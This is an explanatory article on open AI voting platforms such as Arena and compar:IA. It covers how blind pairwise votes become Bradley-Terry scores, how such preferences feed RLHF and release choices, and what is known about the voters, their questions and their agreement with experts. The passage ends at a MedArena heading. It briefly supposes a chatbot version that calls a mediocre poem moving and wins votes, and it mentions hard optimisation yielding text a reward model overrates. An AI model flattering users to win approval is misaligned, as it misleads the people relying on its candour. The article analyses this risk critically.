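# Volunteer voters and the standard of a good AI answer: who rates AI models on open platforms, and how their preferences reach training

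## How open voting on AI answers works

Open evaluation platforms are websites where anyone can put a question to two AI models at once and vote for the better answer. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The largest platform, Arena, began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena in 2024 and took its present name in January 2026. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. The Next Web reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that the large AI companies routinely cite their places in the ranking when they announce a new model.

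The voters are self-selected raters who come to the site of their own accord. No polling firm samples them, and no employer hires or instructs them. Companies nevertheless test models on them before release and can train on their preferences, so the voters' taste may influence products that a far larger public uses.

### One battle

Arena calls a single blind comparison a battle. Suppose a visitor asks whether to repot an orchid while it is in flower. Two answers appear side by side, labelled A and B. Both advise waiting, but A takes three sentences, while B runs to a page, with headings and a list of potting mixes. The visitor can click one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, call a tie or declare both bad. An undecided visitor can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

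The platform's founders explained this design in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They doubted they could get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading rubric, so they asked only which answer was better. They also let users choose their own questions, partly to collect varied material and partly because people are more likely to come if they can ask what they like for free. Conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes are based on one question and one pair of answers.

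The site records a visitor's vote but not the reason for it. Someone who picks a long answer about orchids over a three-sentence one may value its potting advice, or may find a page with headings more convincing. The site also has no answer key, so if both models are wrong about orchids, it is up to the visitor to notice.

The founders hid the names so that a company's reputation would not decide the vote, and they used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model or company name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote still counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the names. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice or chat with one alone. Arena collects this data for research but leaves it out of the ranking. Some of the hidden models are not yet on the market and appear under codenames while the companies that built them test them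 with voters.

### From votes to a score

Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. Letting every model fight every other one often enough is hardly practical: 400 models make 79,800 pairs. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor a single number for strength, and the gap between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other. With s_i and s_j as the Arena scores of models i and j, the formula is:

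P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1, so the probability is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, which is odds of ten to one. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. The curve is the same and only the unit differs.)

The leads at the top of the table are much smaller than that. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints Arena's results in a weekly column whose title means "weekly chart of large AI models". In the column for 16 to 22 November (*AI大模型周榜*, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. For this gap of 24 points, the exponent is −24/400 = −0.06, and 10^(−0.06) is about 0.871. Leaving ties aside, the first-placed model should therefore beat the seventh with a probability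 of 1/1.871, or 53 percent. Against Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, it should win 56 percent of the time. A company can thus pass several competitors by gaining a few extra votes in every hundred, so even a faint preference among the voters is worth a developer's attention.

Arena calculates the scores by running the formula backwards. If model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, the gap that fits best is 400 × log10(64/36), almost exactly 100 points. If B beats a third model, C, at the same rate, A should lead C by 200 points and win 76 battles in 100, even if the two have never been compared. Real votes never match this pattern exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable.

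Turning votes into scores loses some information. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change them, and a score cannot show whether a model's answers are good in any absolute sense. The formula has no term for a tie, though the founders let an outcome take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win. It also has no term for the verdict that both answers were bad. Finally, it pools all voters' preferences. If half of the voters love long answers and the other half hate them, a long-winded model and a terse one get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

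Every score has a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. In September 2026, according to an earlier edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505, plus or minus 4, from 72,099. Their ranges, 1502 to 1512 and 1501 to 1509, largely overlap. Arena shows this uncertainty by publishing a "rank spread" beside the plain rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. No model's range lay wholly above that of Opus 4.6, so it might also have been first.

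How models are paired also affects their scores. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others so that their scores settle sooner. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers who compared several rating systems warned that Bradley-Terry is accurate only when each model has the same number of comparisons, and can otherwise make a new model look stronger than it is. They had more confidence in Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports. Chiang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and gave less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often. This corrects for uneven pairing, but it can't make up for comparisons a new model hasn't yet had.

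Arena has since added style control, which adjusts the calculation for the length and formatting of answers. The basic score still predicts how often visitors to the site will prefer one model's answers to another's.

### How preferences train a chatbot

AI developers used preferences of this kind before Arena existed. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text. Given a question, it may then produce a helpful answer, a rude one or a list of further questions, because this stage does not teach it which one a user would want. Developers teach it this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

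The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, usually as paid work. The group doing this can be small. Chiang and colleagues' table of preference datasets includes an early Anthropic collection of 338,704 conversations from 143 people.

People can't rate everything a chatbot might write, so the developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied here to individual answers rather than whole models, gives the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b as 1 / (1 + e^(r_b − r_a)). If the reward model gives one answer a 2 and the other a 1, it predicts that 73 people in 100 will prefer the first. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the recorded choices as well as possible,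 and it can then score answers that no one has read.

In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the original model, because hard optimization tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

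This procedure can magnify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. A reward model that fits those choices scores the longer answer about 0.2 higher, since ln(55/45) is about 0.2. The difference is small, but training pushes the chatbot towards longer answers each time it writes one. The chatbot may become long-winded with everyone, even though raters chose the shorter answer 45 times in 100.

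Each Arena battle produces a prompt, two answers and a voter's choice between them, which is the kind of data used in RLHF. Arena shares part of this data with the companies whose models it tests. Votes can also shape a chatbot without being used in its training. A company can enter several versions of a model under codenames and release only the one that scores best. The voters then do by hand some of the scoring that a reward model does during training.

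### Written standards and de facto ones

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both are long documents that cover which instructions take precedence and what should happen when a user's wishes conflict with honesty or safety. In both, the company says it wants candour and not flattery. Anyone can read these documents, quote them against the company, or argue for changes. Developers can also use such documents in training, for example by having a model compare two answers against written principles and then training on its verdicts as if people had given them.

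A de facto specification is the standard of a good answer that results from what a company measures and rewards. Nobody drafts it, and outsiders have to infer it from how the models behave. It will often agree with the company's written standard, because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one when they can tell the difference. But the two can conflict. For example, a user might submit a mediocre poem and ask for an opinion. One version of a chatbot points out the weak lines, and another calls the poem moving. The first version is better under the written standard. If voters prefer the second, and the company keeps whichever version wins more votes, users will get the second even if the written standard stays the same.

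If a company keeps the version of its model that wins votes, the voters have helped to define "good". In a 2025 account of how the platform works, LMArena told its voters that "Your preferences have already changed how models are trained", and added that they had affected which models companies release. LMArena has an interest in looking influential, and it named no model that had changed in this way. It also conceded that each company decides how much human preferences should count. The votes therefore likely matter more to some companies than to others, and a high rank alone does not show that a company tuned its model to achieve it.

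One argument for using volunteers is that they ask questions they actually have and judge the answers for their own purposes, which a hired rater working through a list cannot do. LMArena also argued that the votes are of high quality because nobody pays for them, and that the crowd includes specialists whom a labelling firm could not hire. But Chiang and colleagues wrote that they offered more than 50 models free of charge to encourage people to take part, so some visitors presumably come for the free chatbots and vote in passing, which weakens LMArena's first argument. Establishing whether the specialists are there, and whether they vote on the questions they understand, requires evidence about who the voters are and what they ask.

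### From research project to company

Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 as an open-source project run by the research group LMSYS (2024) and Berkeley's SkyLab. Two postdoctoral researchers, Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica turned it into a company in April 2025. It has since raised $250 million and sells evaluations to the firms whose models it ranks. The original site compared only written answers. Arena now has separate rankings for code, images, video, web search and longer tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

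Published figures for Arena's size vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The two fullest recent sets come from January 2026, when LMArena announced a funding round in a blog post and a press release (LMArena, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Votes since April 2023 | January 2024 | Chiang and colleagues |
| Over 1 million | Visitors, whether or not they voted | March 2024 | Chiang and colleagues |
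| 50 million | Votes since May 2025 in text, image, video and other categories | January 2026 | LMArena |
| Over 5 million | Users per month | January 2026 | LMArena |
| Over 60 million | Conversations per month, with or without a vote | January 2026 | LMArena |
| Over 10 million | "Evaluations", on a basis the article leaves open | June 2026 | The Next Web |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the figure of 50 million votes from five months earlier. It may cover only part of the site or be out of date. Eight months of voting produced fewer votes than the 60 million conversations held in a single month, so most conversations on the site evidently end without a vote. A user in the January figures is therefore anyone who used Arena, quite possibly just to chat with a model for free. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 people who had voted as of January 2024.

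## Who the volunteers are: numbers, countries, languages and heavy users

Chiang and colleagues counted voters by internet address. By January 2024, 90,051 addresses had sent in 243,329 votes, an average of 2.7 each. Most of what outsiders know about the voters comes from the address behind each vote, the time of the vote and the language of the question. The vote data that Arena has released to researchers seems to have no column for age, sex, education or country. LMArena promises its users that it shares "just the conversation and votes", which protects their privacy but means that researchers have to infer who the voters are.

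### How many people vote

The best record is a log of 1.8 million battles up to August 2024. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, published it so that others could recalculate the ranking. The log contains 491,867 voter identifiers, which are scrambled codes that LMSYS derived from network addresses. Each identifier has fewer than four votes on average. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the log to show that voters became harder to please over time.

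For later years, the figures come from Arena, its investors and second-hand reports. LMArena reported 5 million monthly users in January 2026. Senkut, Deng and colleagues at Felicis, which had invested in Arena, wrote in *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models* that these users make over 4 million comparisons a month. Even if every comparison came from a different person, about a fifth of the users would not have voted that month, and the true share must be larger because some people vote many times.

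The research firm Sacra reported that Arena had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, and running totals of 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The Next Web reported 10 million "evaluations" in the same month, which may be the visitor figure under another name. In August, the notes to 20VC's *Arena CEO* (2026), a podcast interview with Arena's chief executive, mentioned "more than 30 million monthly users". I would be wary of concluding that the audience tripled in two months, since neither source defines a visitor or a user. Arena describes its public as "tens of millions" of people and, on the same page, as a community of more than 5 million.

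The number of votes is better supported than the number of voters, since Sacra's figure of 82 million votes is consistent with the 50 million that LMArena announced in January.

These votes are spread over many separate rankings, some of which draw far fewer voters. For the web-search ranking, Angelopoulos, Darrell and colleagues (2025) released about 12,000 votes from 24,000 conversations.

### Languages and countries

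In the early data, 77 percent of conversations were in English, 5 percent were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2 percent. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found more than 100 languages in use by mid-2025, with English at slightly more than half. That analysis counted only the first vote of each session on the redesigned site, so that one very active visitor could not skew the shares.

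Most of the change came well before 2025. The economist El Hadi Caoui compared two sets of released battles, and the log that Chen and colleagues used provides another measurement.

| Period | Share in English | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to January 2024 | 77% | 243,329 conversations with a vote | Chiang and colleagues |
| May 2023 to August 2024 | 57% | 1.26 million votes on models that stayed unchanged | Chen and colleagues |
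| June to August 2024 | 54% | 106,134 released battles | Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* |
| April to July 2025 | 52.5% | 135,634 released battles | Caoui |

The second row overlaps with the first, but 92 percent of its votes date from 2024. English therefore seems to have lost most of its lead within a few months of January 2024, while Arena was still a university project. The four sets differ in how their compilers selected battles, so a difference of two or three points between rows means little.

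The early ranking mostly reflected the preferences of people who asked their questions in English, and it contained almost no information about answers in smaller languages. French, for example, had a share below 2 percent, or fewer than 4,900 conversations. Arena had about 50 models at the time, which form 1,225 pairs, so there was an average of at most four French votes per pair.

The language of a question is a poor guide to the voter's country. A question in English may come from Lagos, Amsterdam or Chicago, and many people in countries with other languages write to chatbots in English. LMArena said in January 2026 that its users came from 150 countries, but it did not say how many came from each. That would be true even if nearly all of them lived in the United States. Arena could estimate a voter's country from the network address, but outsiders can't, because the public log contains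 only scrambled codes instead of addresses.

### Heavy voters

Chen and colleagues studied the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed, and found that the most active 1 percent of identifiers cast 22 percent of them. These roughly 4,000 identifiers averaged 69 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5. The 6 percent of identifiers that were active over at least a month, a group that overlaps with the most active 1 percent, cast 29 percent of the votes.

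Arena's calculation gives a person's hundredth vote as much weight as the first, so a typical heavy voter counts for as much as 28 ordinary ones. Suppose heavy voters choose a model in 60 percent of its battles against an equally strong rival, and everyone else chooses it in 50 percent. Heavy voters cast 22 percent of the votes, so they would raise the model's overall share to 52.2 percent and add about 15 points to its Arena score. That is enough to pass several competitors near the top of the table.

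It is unclear whether heavy voters prefer different models. Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the top 1 percent and got nearly the same result, but that analysis concerned how often voters reject both answers, not which models they prefer. However, within the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

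Some heavy voters hardly judged the answers. Chiang and colleagues identified by hand 25 suspicious users whose questions were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. They then tried a statistical test that compares an address's votes with everyone else's votes on the same pairs of models. At one setting, the test caught 13 of the 25 and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. It missed the other 12 mostly because they behaved normally some of the time.

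All these figures treat a network address as a person, but Chen and colleagues warn that an identifier follows "a device or network rather than a person". A student hall may share one address, so that a hundred occasional voters are counted as one heavy user, which makes votes look more concentrated than they are. Someone who votes from home, from the office and on a phone is counted as three people, and many internet providers change a household's address from time to time, which makes votes look less concentrated. It is impossible to tell from the log which error is larger.

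More recent data can't settle the question either. Arena's 2025 release labels sessions, each a single continuous conversation, and Caoui notes that researchers can't follow a user from one session to the next. Someone who returned every day for three months would look like 90 different people. About 70 percent of the votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes, so a few people vote many times in one sitting, but the data doesn't show how often they come back. Arena itself could probably identify repeat voters better, because an account is a better sign of a single person than an address is. Half of its users were logged in by late 2025, according to the notes to an interview with its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*.

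### Age, sex and occupation

The description of voters as technical people goes back to the founders. Chiang and colleagues wrote that they "anticipate" mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, but offered no survey to support this. Almost two years later, Caoui described the users as researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, also without data on who they were.

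The guess is reasonable because, in the early record, daily votes jumped whenever Arena added models or updated the ranking, and people who follow AI news would be the first to notice either. But many of today's visitors may have come for other reasons, since the site now also generates images and video.

One figure on occupation is public. According to the notes to the Latent Space interview, 25 percent of users "do software for a living." That is far above the share of programmers in any country's workforce, but three in four users do something else, so "mostly engineers" is a doubtful description. The figure also covers all users, and programmers may be more or less likely than other users to vote.

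It is also unclear how Arena arrived at it. Summify's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an automated summary of the same interview, mentions surveys, an analysis of users' questions, and a concern about response bias (people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it). The summary gets an early backer's name wrong, so it is weak evidence even for these points.

There appear to be no published figures on voters' age, sex or education. People often describe Arena's voters as mostly male, which may well be true, but any percentage given is an estimate without data. Figures for AI users in general are not a safe substitute, because that population has changed quickly. Among ChatGPT users whose names suggested a sex, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

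The gap in the record matters because different kinds of people can prefer different models. Scale Labs, which runs a rival ranking called Showdown and records its raters' professions, found that profession significantly affected the ranking. On coding tasks, software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models. If the same is true on Arena, a change in the mix of visitors could reorder the models there even if the models stayed the same. Nobody outside the company could tell whether a model rose because it improved or because the mix of visitors changed.

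### Design Arena and compar:IA

Design Arena, another open platform, asks visitors to compare things AI models have made, such as websites, games, logos, slides and videos. Like Arena, it offers free use of the models, ranks them with a Bradley-Terry model and sells evaluations and preference data to AI companies. Design Arena's *Our users* describes a "global community of voters" and reports what people ask the models to build and how satisfied they sound, as judged by a language model. Neither statistic shows whether the voters are professional designers, programmers who need a web page or people passing the time.

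A few voters can decide a model's place. According to Sacra, a model on Design Arena needs around 200 comparisons before the platform treats its score as reliable. Three voters as busy as Arena's top 1 percent could supply that many. Even with 200 different voters, the margin of error for the model's win rate against an equal opponent would be about 7 percentage points either way, or roughly 50 points on Arena's scale.

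France's Ministry of Culture runs a platform called compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Its visitors also compare two unnamed models, but most are French speakers from the general public. The ministry told the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025), which keeps a register of open technology, that the site had had more than 300,000 users in France. *compar:IA* (2026), the team's paper, reports over 600,000 questions and more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, which is again less than one vote per user. The team publishes the conversations and votes, except those in which it detects personal data. It has also begun to offer the site in other languages, including Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian.

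These voters are also volunteers, since the ministry opened a website rather than drawing a sample. Their ranking surprised many people. In late 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both Flash models are light, fast versions, not Google's most capable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was seventh, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed the top ten.

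The result drew wide interest and considerable criticism, according to aivancity, a French school that specialises in AI. The school itself objected that the votes favour "consumer-grade" models with agreeable answers over specialised ones, and that they can't establish whether an answer is true. It called the ranking a "barometer of perception". It has an interest in the dispute, since it promotes its own rankings as a sounder alternative. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* likewise presents the ranking as the subjective preferences of its users, and states that it is not an official recommendation, a test of technical performance or a check on accuracy. Readers who see a French model at the top of a ranking on a French government website may still take it for an endorsement.

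National loyalty is an unlikely explanation for Mistral's success, because voters don't see the models' names until they have chosen. Chance is also unlikely. In the ranking of 16 June 2026, a Mistral model from August 2025, evidently Medium 3.1, was still second after 5,604 votes and could plausibly have been as low as about ninth. An Anthropic model from September 2025, evidently Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was 29th after 4,677 votes and could not plausibly have been higher than about 16th, so these voters did prefer the Mistral model. Many other ranks are much less certain. OpenAI's best entry, for example, was 18th, but its true rank could have been anywhere from about 4th to 28th.

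It is harder to say why the result differs from Arena's, where two Anthropic models led in September 2026. French speakers may have different tastes, or Mistral's models may write better French. The platforms also offer different selections of models, and compar:IA counts users' reactions to individual answers along with their votes. Since both platforms have released data, a researcher could limit the comparison to French conversations involving models on both sites. If the order still differed, the most likely cause would be differences between the voters.

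## What volunteers ask, and what they are competent to judge

Arena's voters write the questions as well as judging the answers, so their interests determine which abilities count towards the ranking. The gap between two models can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues drew 30 questions from each of several topics and had a language model compare the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons about programming games in Python, but only 53 percent of those about film recommendations. On Arena's scale, these results correspond to leads of almost 590 points and 23 points.

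### Arena's questions and ChatGPT's

When LMArena counted its users' languages in mid-2025, it also sorted their prompts by category. The shares below cover late May to late July.

| Category | Share of prompts | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | Prompts that meet most of seven criteria of difficulty |
| Coding | 25.8% | Anything involving computer code |
| Instruction following | 21.0% | Detailed requirements for the form or content of the answer |
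| Multi-turn | 17.8% | Conversations with more than one question |
| Long queries | 13.5% | Prompts of more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | Stories, poems, jokes and other requests that need imagination |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | Problems that need calculation or deduction |

The shares add up to 134 percent because a prompt can belong to several categories. For example, a request to fix a long program pasted into the prompt may count under coding, hard prompts and long queries.

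ChatGPT's users ask for rather different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. A language model sorted messages into 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The Harvard economist David Deming, a co-author, gave the shares on the blog Forklightning. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, made up 28.3 percent of messages, writing 28.1 percent and searching for information 21.3 percent. Programming made up 4.2 percent, much less than Deming had expected.

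Coding is about six times as common on Arena as on ChatGPT. The true difference may be smaller, since Arena counts anything that involves code, while the ChatGPT study gave each message a single topic. The study also covers only consumer plans, as OpenAI notes, and many programmers use company accounts or specialised coding tools. But technical help, the broader group that includes programming, fell from nearly 12 percent of ChatGPT messages to 5 percent within a year, while LMArena reported a substantial rise in coding.

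Arena's larger share of coding prompts helps models that are good at code. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its coding battles against a rival and half of the others. With Arena's share of coding, it would win 52.6 percent overall and lead by 18 rating points. With ChatGPT's share, it would win 50.4 percent and lead by 3.

The mix of questions matters less to the overall ranking. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues compared model rankings across categories and found them fairly similar, though the rankings for technical categories resembled each other more than they resembled the one for creative writing. There were exceptions even among strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini did well on mathematics and hard prompts but poorly on creative writing, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on creative writing but poorly on code.

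It is debatable whether Arena should match ChatGPT's mix of questions. Film recommendations barely separated GPT-4 from Llama 2, so a site full of everyday questions would need far more votes to tell models apart. A ranking that leans towards code and hard problems is probably a better guide to which model is most capable, though it is a worse guide to which one most people would like best for their own questions.

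### How a model labels the questions

Arena has too many prompts for people to sort by hand, so for most categories its researchers write a checklist and a language model decides whether each prompt meets enough of the items. Under the creative writing checklist, a request for a thank-you email does not qualify, but a request for a "humorously sarcastic" one does. Most of the writing that people do with ChatGPT would fall outside this category, because it largely consists of editing and translating their own text.

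*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) defines a prompt as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. "What is cake" meets one. A request for the exact amounts of nutrients for growing lettuce in water meets six, although a keen gardener could answer it. A question about how to comfort a grieving friend would probably miss the threshold because it has little to do with technical accuracy, but it could still be difficult to answer well.

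The coding category instead uses a keyword rule, which searches both the question and the answers for code blocks, commands and the names of programming languages. The coding share could therefore rise because models put more code in their answers, even if voters' interests stayed the same.

In 2025, LMArena replaced the model it used to label prompts by category, switching from Meta's Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had tested both against a panel of four larger models, and counted a prompt in a category if at least two of the four put it there. For each category, the test measured precision, which is the share of the prompts a model labelled that the panel also labelled, and recall, which is the share of the panel's prompts that the model also labelled. Recall divided by precision is the number of prompts a model labels for each one the panel labels.

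| Category | Labelled by Llama 3 70B per 100 of the panel's | Labelled by DeepSeek-V3 per 100 of the panel's | Effect of the switch on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 157 | 79 | Falls by half |
| Hard prompts | 63 | 76 | Rises by a fifth |
| Mathematics | 112 | 108 | Falls by 4% |
| Creative writing | 98 | 98 | None |

LMArena attributed a sharp drop in instruction following to the new model, and the table supports this. The table also suggests that the switch caused part of the rise in hard prompts. They made up about 20 percent of prompts in May 2024 and 37 percent in mid-2025, but the old model would have labeled only about 31 percent of the later prompts as hard. So voters probably did ask harder questions, though the increase was smaller than it looks. The share of creative writing fell over the same period, and the switch can't explain that. These corrections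 are rough because LMArena used a small set of prompts for the test.

A panel of language models labeled about half of the prompts in mid-2025 as hard. Because the labels come from models, nobody knows how closely they match what the voters would say about their own questions.

### Greetings, riddles and repeats

Many first-time visitors just type "hello". Nobody can learn much about two models from their replies to a greeting, so in May 2024 the team capped the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, at 25 occurrences each. This removed 8.6 percent of all votes.

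Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The researchers converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and counted two prompts as duplicates if their lists were similar enough. On a typical day, about 75 percent of prompts did not duplicate any prompt from an earlier day. Greetings made up 2.1 percent of prompts, and fewer than 1 percent of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that models may have seen in training.

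Many of the repeats came from people who asked a question, voted, and then put the same question to two new models. Arena welcomes this habit because it makes a person's votes more consistent, but it also lets one person's question count several times. About 65 percent of prompts were new when same-day repeats were included, and 80 percent were new when each user's own repeats were left out. (Arena's post also gives 65 percent as the share of repeats, but that does not fit the 80 percent figure.)

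Other repeated prompts are riddles that language models have a reputation for getting wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. People try them when a new model comes out. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of new prompts dropped and the strawberry question was among the most common prompts.

*Chatbot Arena Categories* includes more example prompts that test the models. One asks for a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE", and another asks for the billionth largest prime number, which does not exist because there are infinitely many primes. These examples show that some voters are testing the models and have no use for the answer, which weakens the argument that volunteers are good judges because they ask what they want to know. The team picked the examples, so they don't show how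 common such prompts are.

### Checking the crowd against experts

Voters who set a riddle usually know the solution, but those with a real question often ask because they don't know the answer, which leaves them poorly placed to notice a mistake. Homework is a likely example. The share of hard prompts on Arena rises during the school year, and Li and colleagues suspected that students were the reason. Each pair of answers normally gets a single vote, so the record doesn't show whether a better-informed person would have agreed.

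Chiang and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The students had instructions to check facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle. Chiang and colleagues call them experts, although they were careful readers rather than specialists in the subjects of the questions.

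The crowd agreed with the experts in 73 to 83 percent of battles, and the authors concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so two voters who usually favored it would often agree by chance. Against Llama 2, it won 81.2 percent of the battles according to the crowd and 89.4 percent according to the first expert. If the crowd and the expert had voted independently at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75 percent of cases. The table gives this chance level in brackets. The calculation leaves out ties, so the true level may be somewhat lower.

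| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% (75%) | 77.8% (73%) | 89.8% (79%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% (67%) | 83.1% (71%) | 79.4% (76%) |

The crowd did no better than chance in one of the four comparisons and beat chance by 5 to 12 points in the other three. The experts didn't always agree with each other, mostly because some questions had no correct answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap mainly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

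The check is better evidence for the ranking than for any single vote. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each of the weaker models, but they differed over the size of its lead. The crowd's votes put it about 250 points ahead of Llama 2, while the experts' votes put it 330 to 370 points ahead. If voters miss errors at random, the stronger model still comes out ahead, but by less than it should. If they miss errors more often in fluent, confident answers, a model that writes such answers scores higher than it should.

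GPT-4-Turbo was also a much stronger model than Llama 2 13B. Today's leading models are much more evenly matched, and their mistakes are harder to spot than Llama 2 13B's. Volunteers who could recognise GPT-4-Turbo as the better model in 2024 may not be able to tell which of two current models is right about a point of tax law.

### Expert questions and expert people

Since November 2025, Arena has published a separate ranking called Arena Expert, which uses only the hardest prompts. It also offers rankings by occupation. Arena (2026) describes the expert ranking as based on "prompts created by expert contributors", but both types of ranking select votes by prompt, and Arena does not check anyone's profession. If a student pastes in a question from a cardiology exam, the student's vote on the answers can therefore count as an expert's.

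Counting only expert prompts changes the scores a lot. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that, in data from 1 December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1465 points in the general ranking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460. On expert prompts, Grok fell to 1440 and Opus rose to 1545. The general scores predict an almost even contest, while the expert scores predict that Opus wins 65 percent of the time. Models that reason at length before they answer gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9.

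LMArena may be right to attribute the wider gaps to the "higher standards that experts expect", but the data would look the same if ordinary voters had judged all the battles and Opus were better at difficult questions. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing who is voting.

Scale's Showdown has that information. Its voters are Scale's contributors, people who do annotation work for the company and have sent it a résumé. They can use many models for free in a chat application, for personal purposes as well as for work. The application sometimes invites them to compare two answers, and they can skip the comparison or opt out altogether. They are partly recruits and partly volunteers, because Scale recruited them but they choose whether to vote and what to ask.

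*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 of these battles, from May 2024 to November 2025. A language model sorted each voter's latest job title into one of 12 professions. The study then compared a statistical model that predicted votes from the competing AI models and the style of their answers with one that also used the voter's profession. The second always fits at least as well, because it has 209 extra numbers to adjust. If profession were irrelevant, the usual measure of improvement would be around 209, give or take about 20. It was 393, and with the topic of the prompt held fixed it was still 305, far more than chance would produce.

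The drop from 393 to 305 suggests that professions' preferences differ partly because their members ask about different things. The 305 may still include some of this effect, because the topics were broad. For example, technology covers both running large-scale software infrastructure and building and managing AI models, but technology professionals asked half of the questions about the first and 19 percent of those about the second. A few prolific voters could also account for some of a profession's apparent preferences. With more than 100,000 battles, a test can detect differences too small to matter to anyone choosing a model.

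Software engineers and other voters ranked models differently on coding tasks. Gu and colleagues compared the two groups in 32,535 battles, and all four models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family scored clearly higher with the engineers. Engineers may notice faults that others miss, or they may ask for different kinds of code.

In Scale's records, health professionals sent 11 percent of the questions about health, and legal professionals sent under 4 percent of those about law. The professionals asked harder questions than laypeople did. Gu and colleagues rated 61 percent of the medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 51 percent of the lawyers'. Laypeople asked more about exercise, tiredness and skin conditions. If Arena's visitors are at all similar, most of its votes on medical answers come from people without medical training.

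### Clinicians on MedArena

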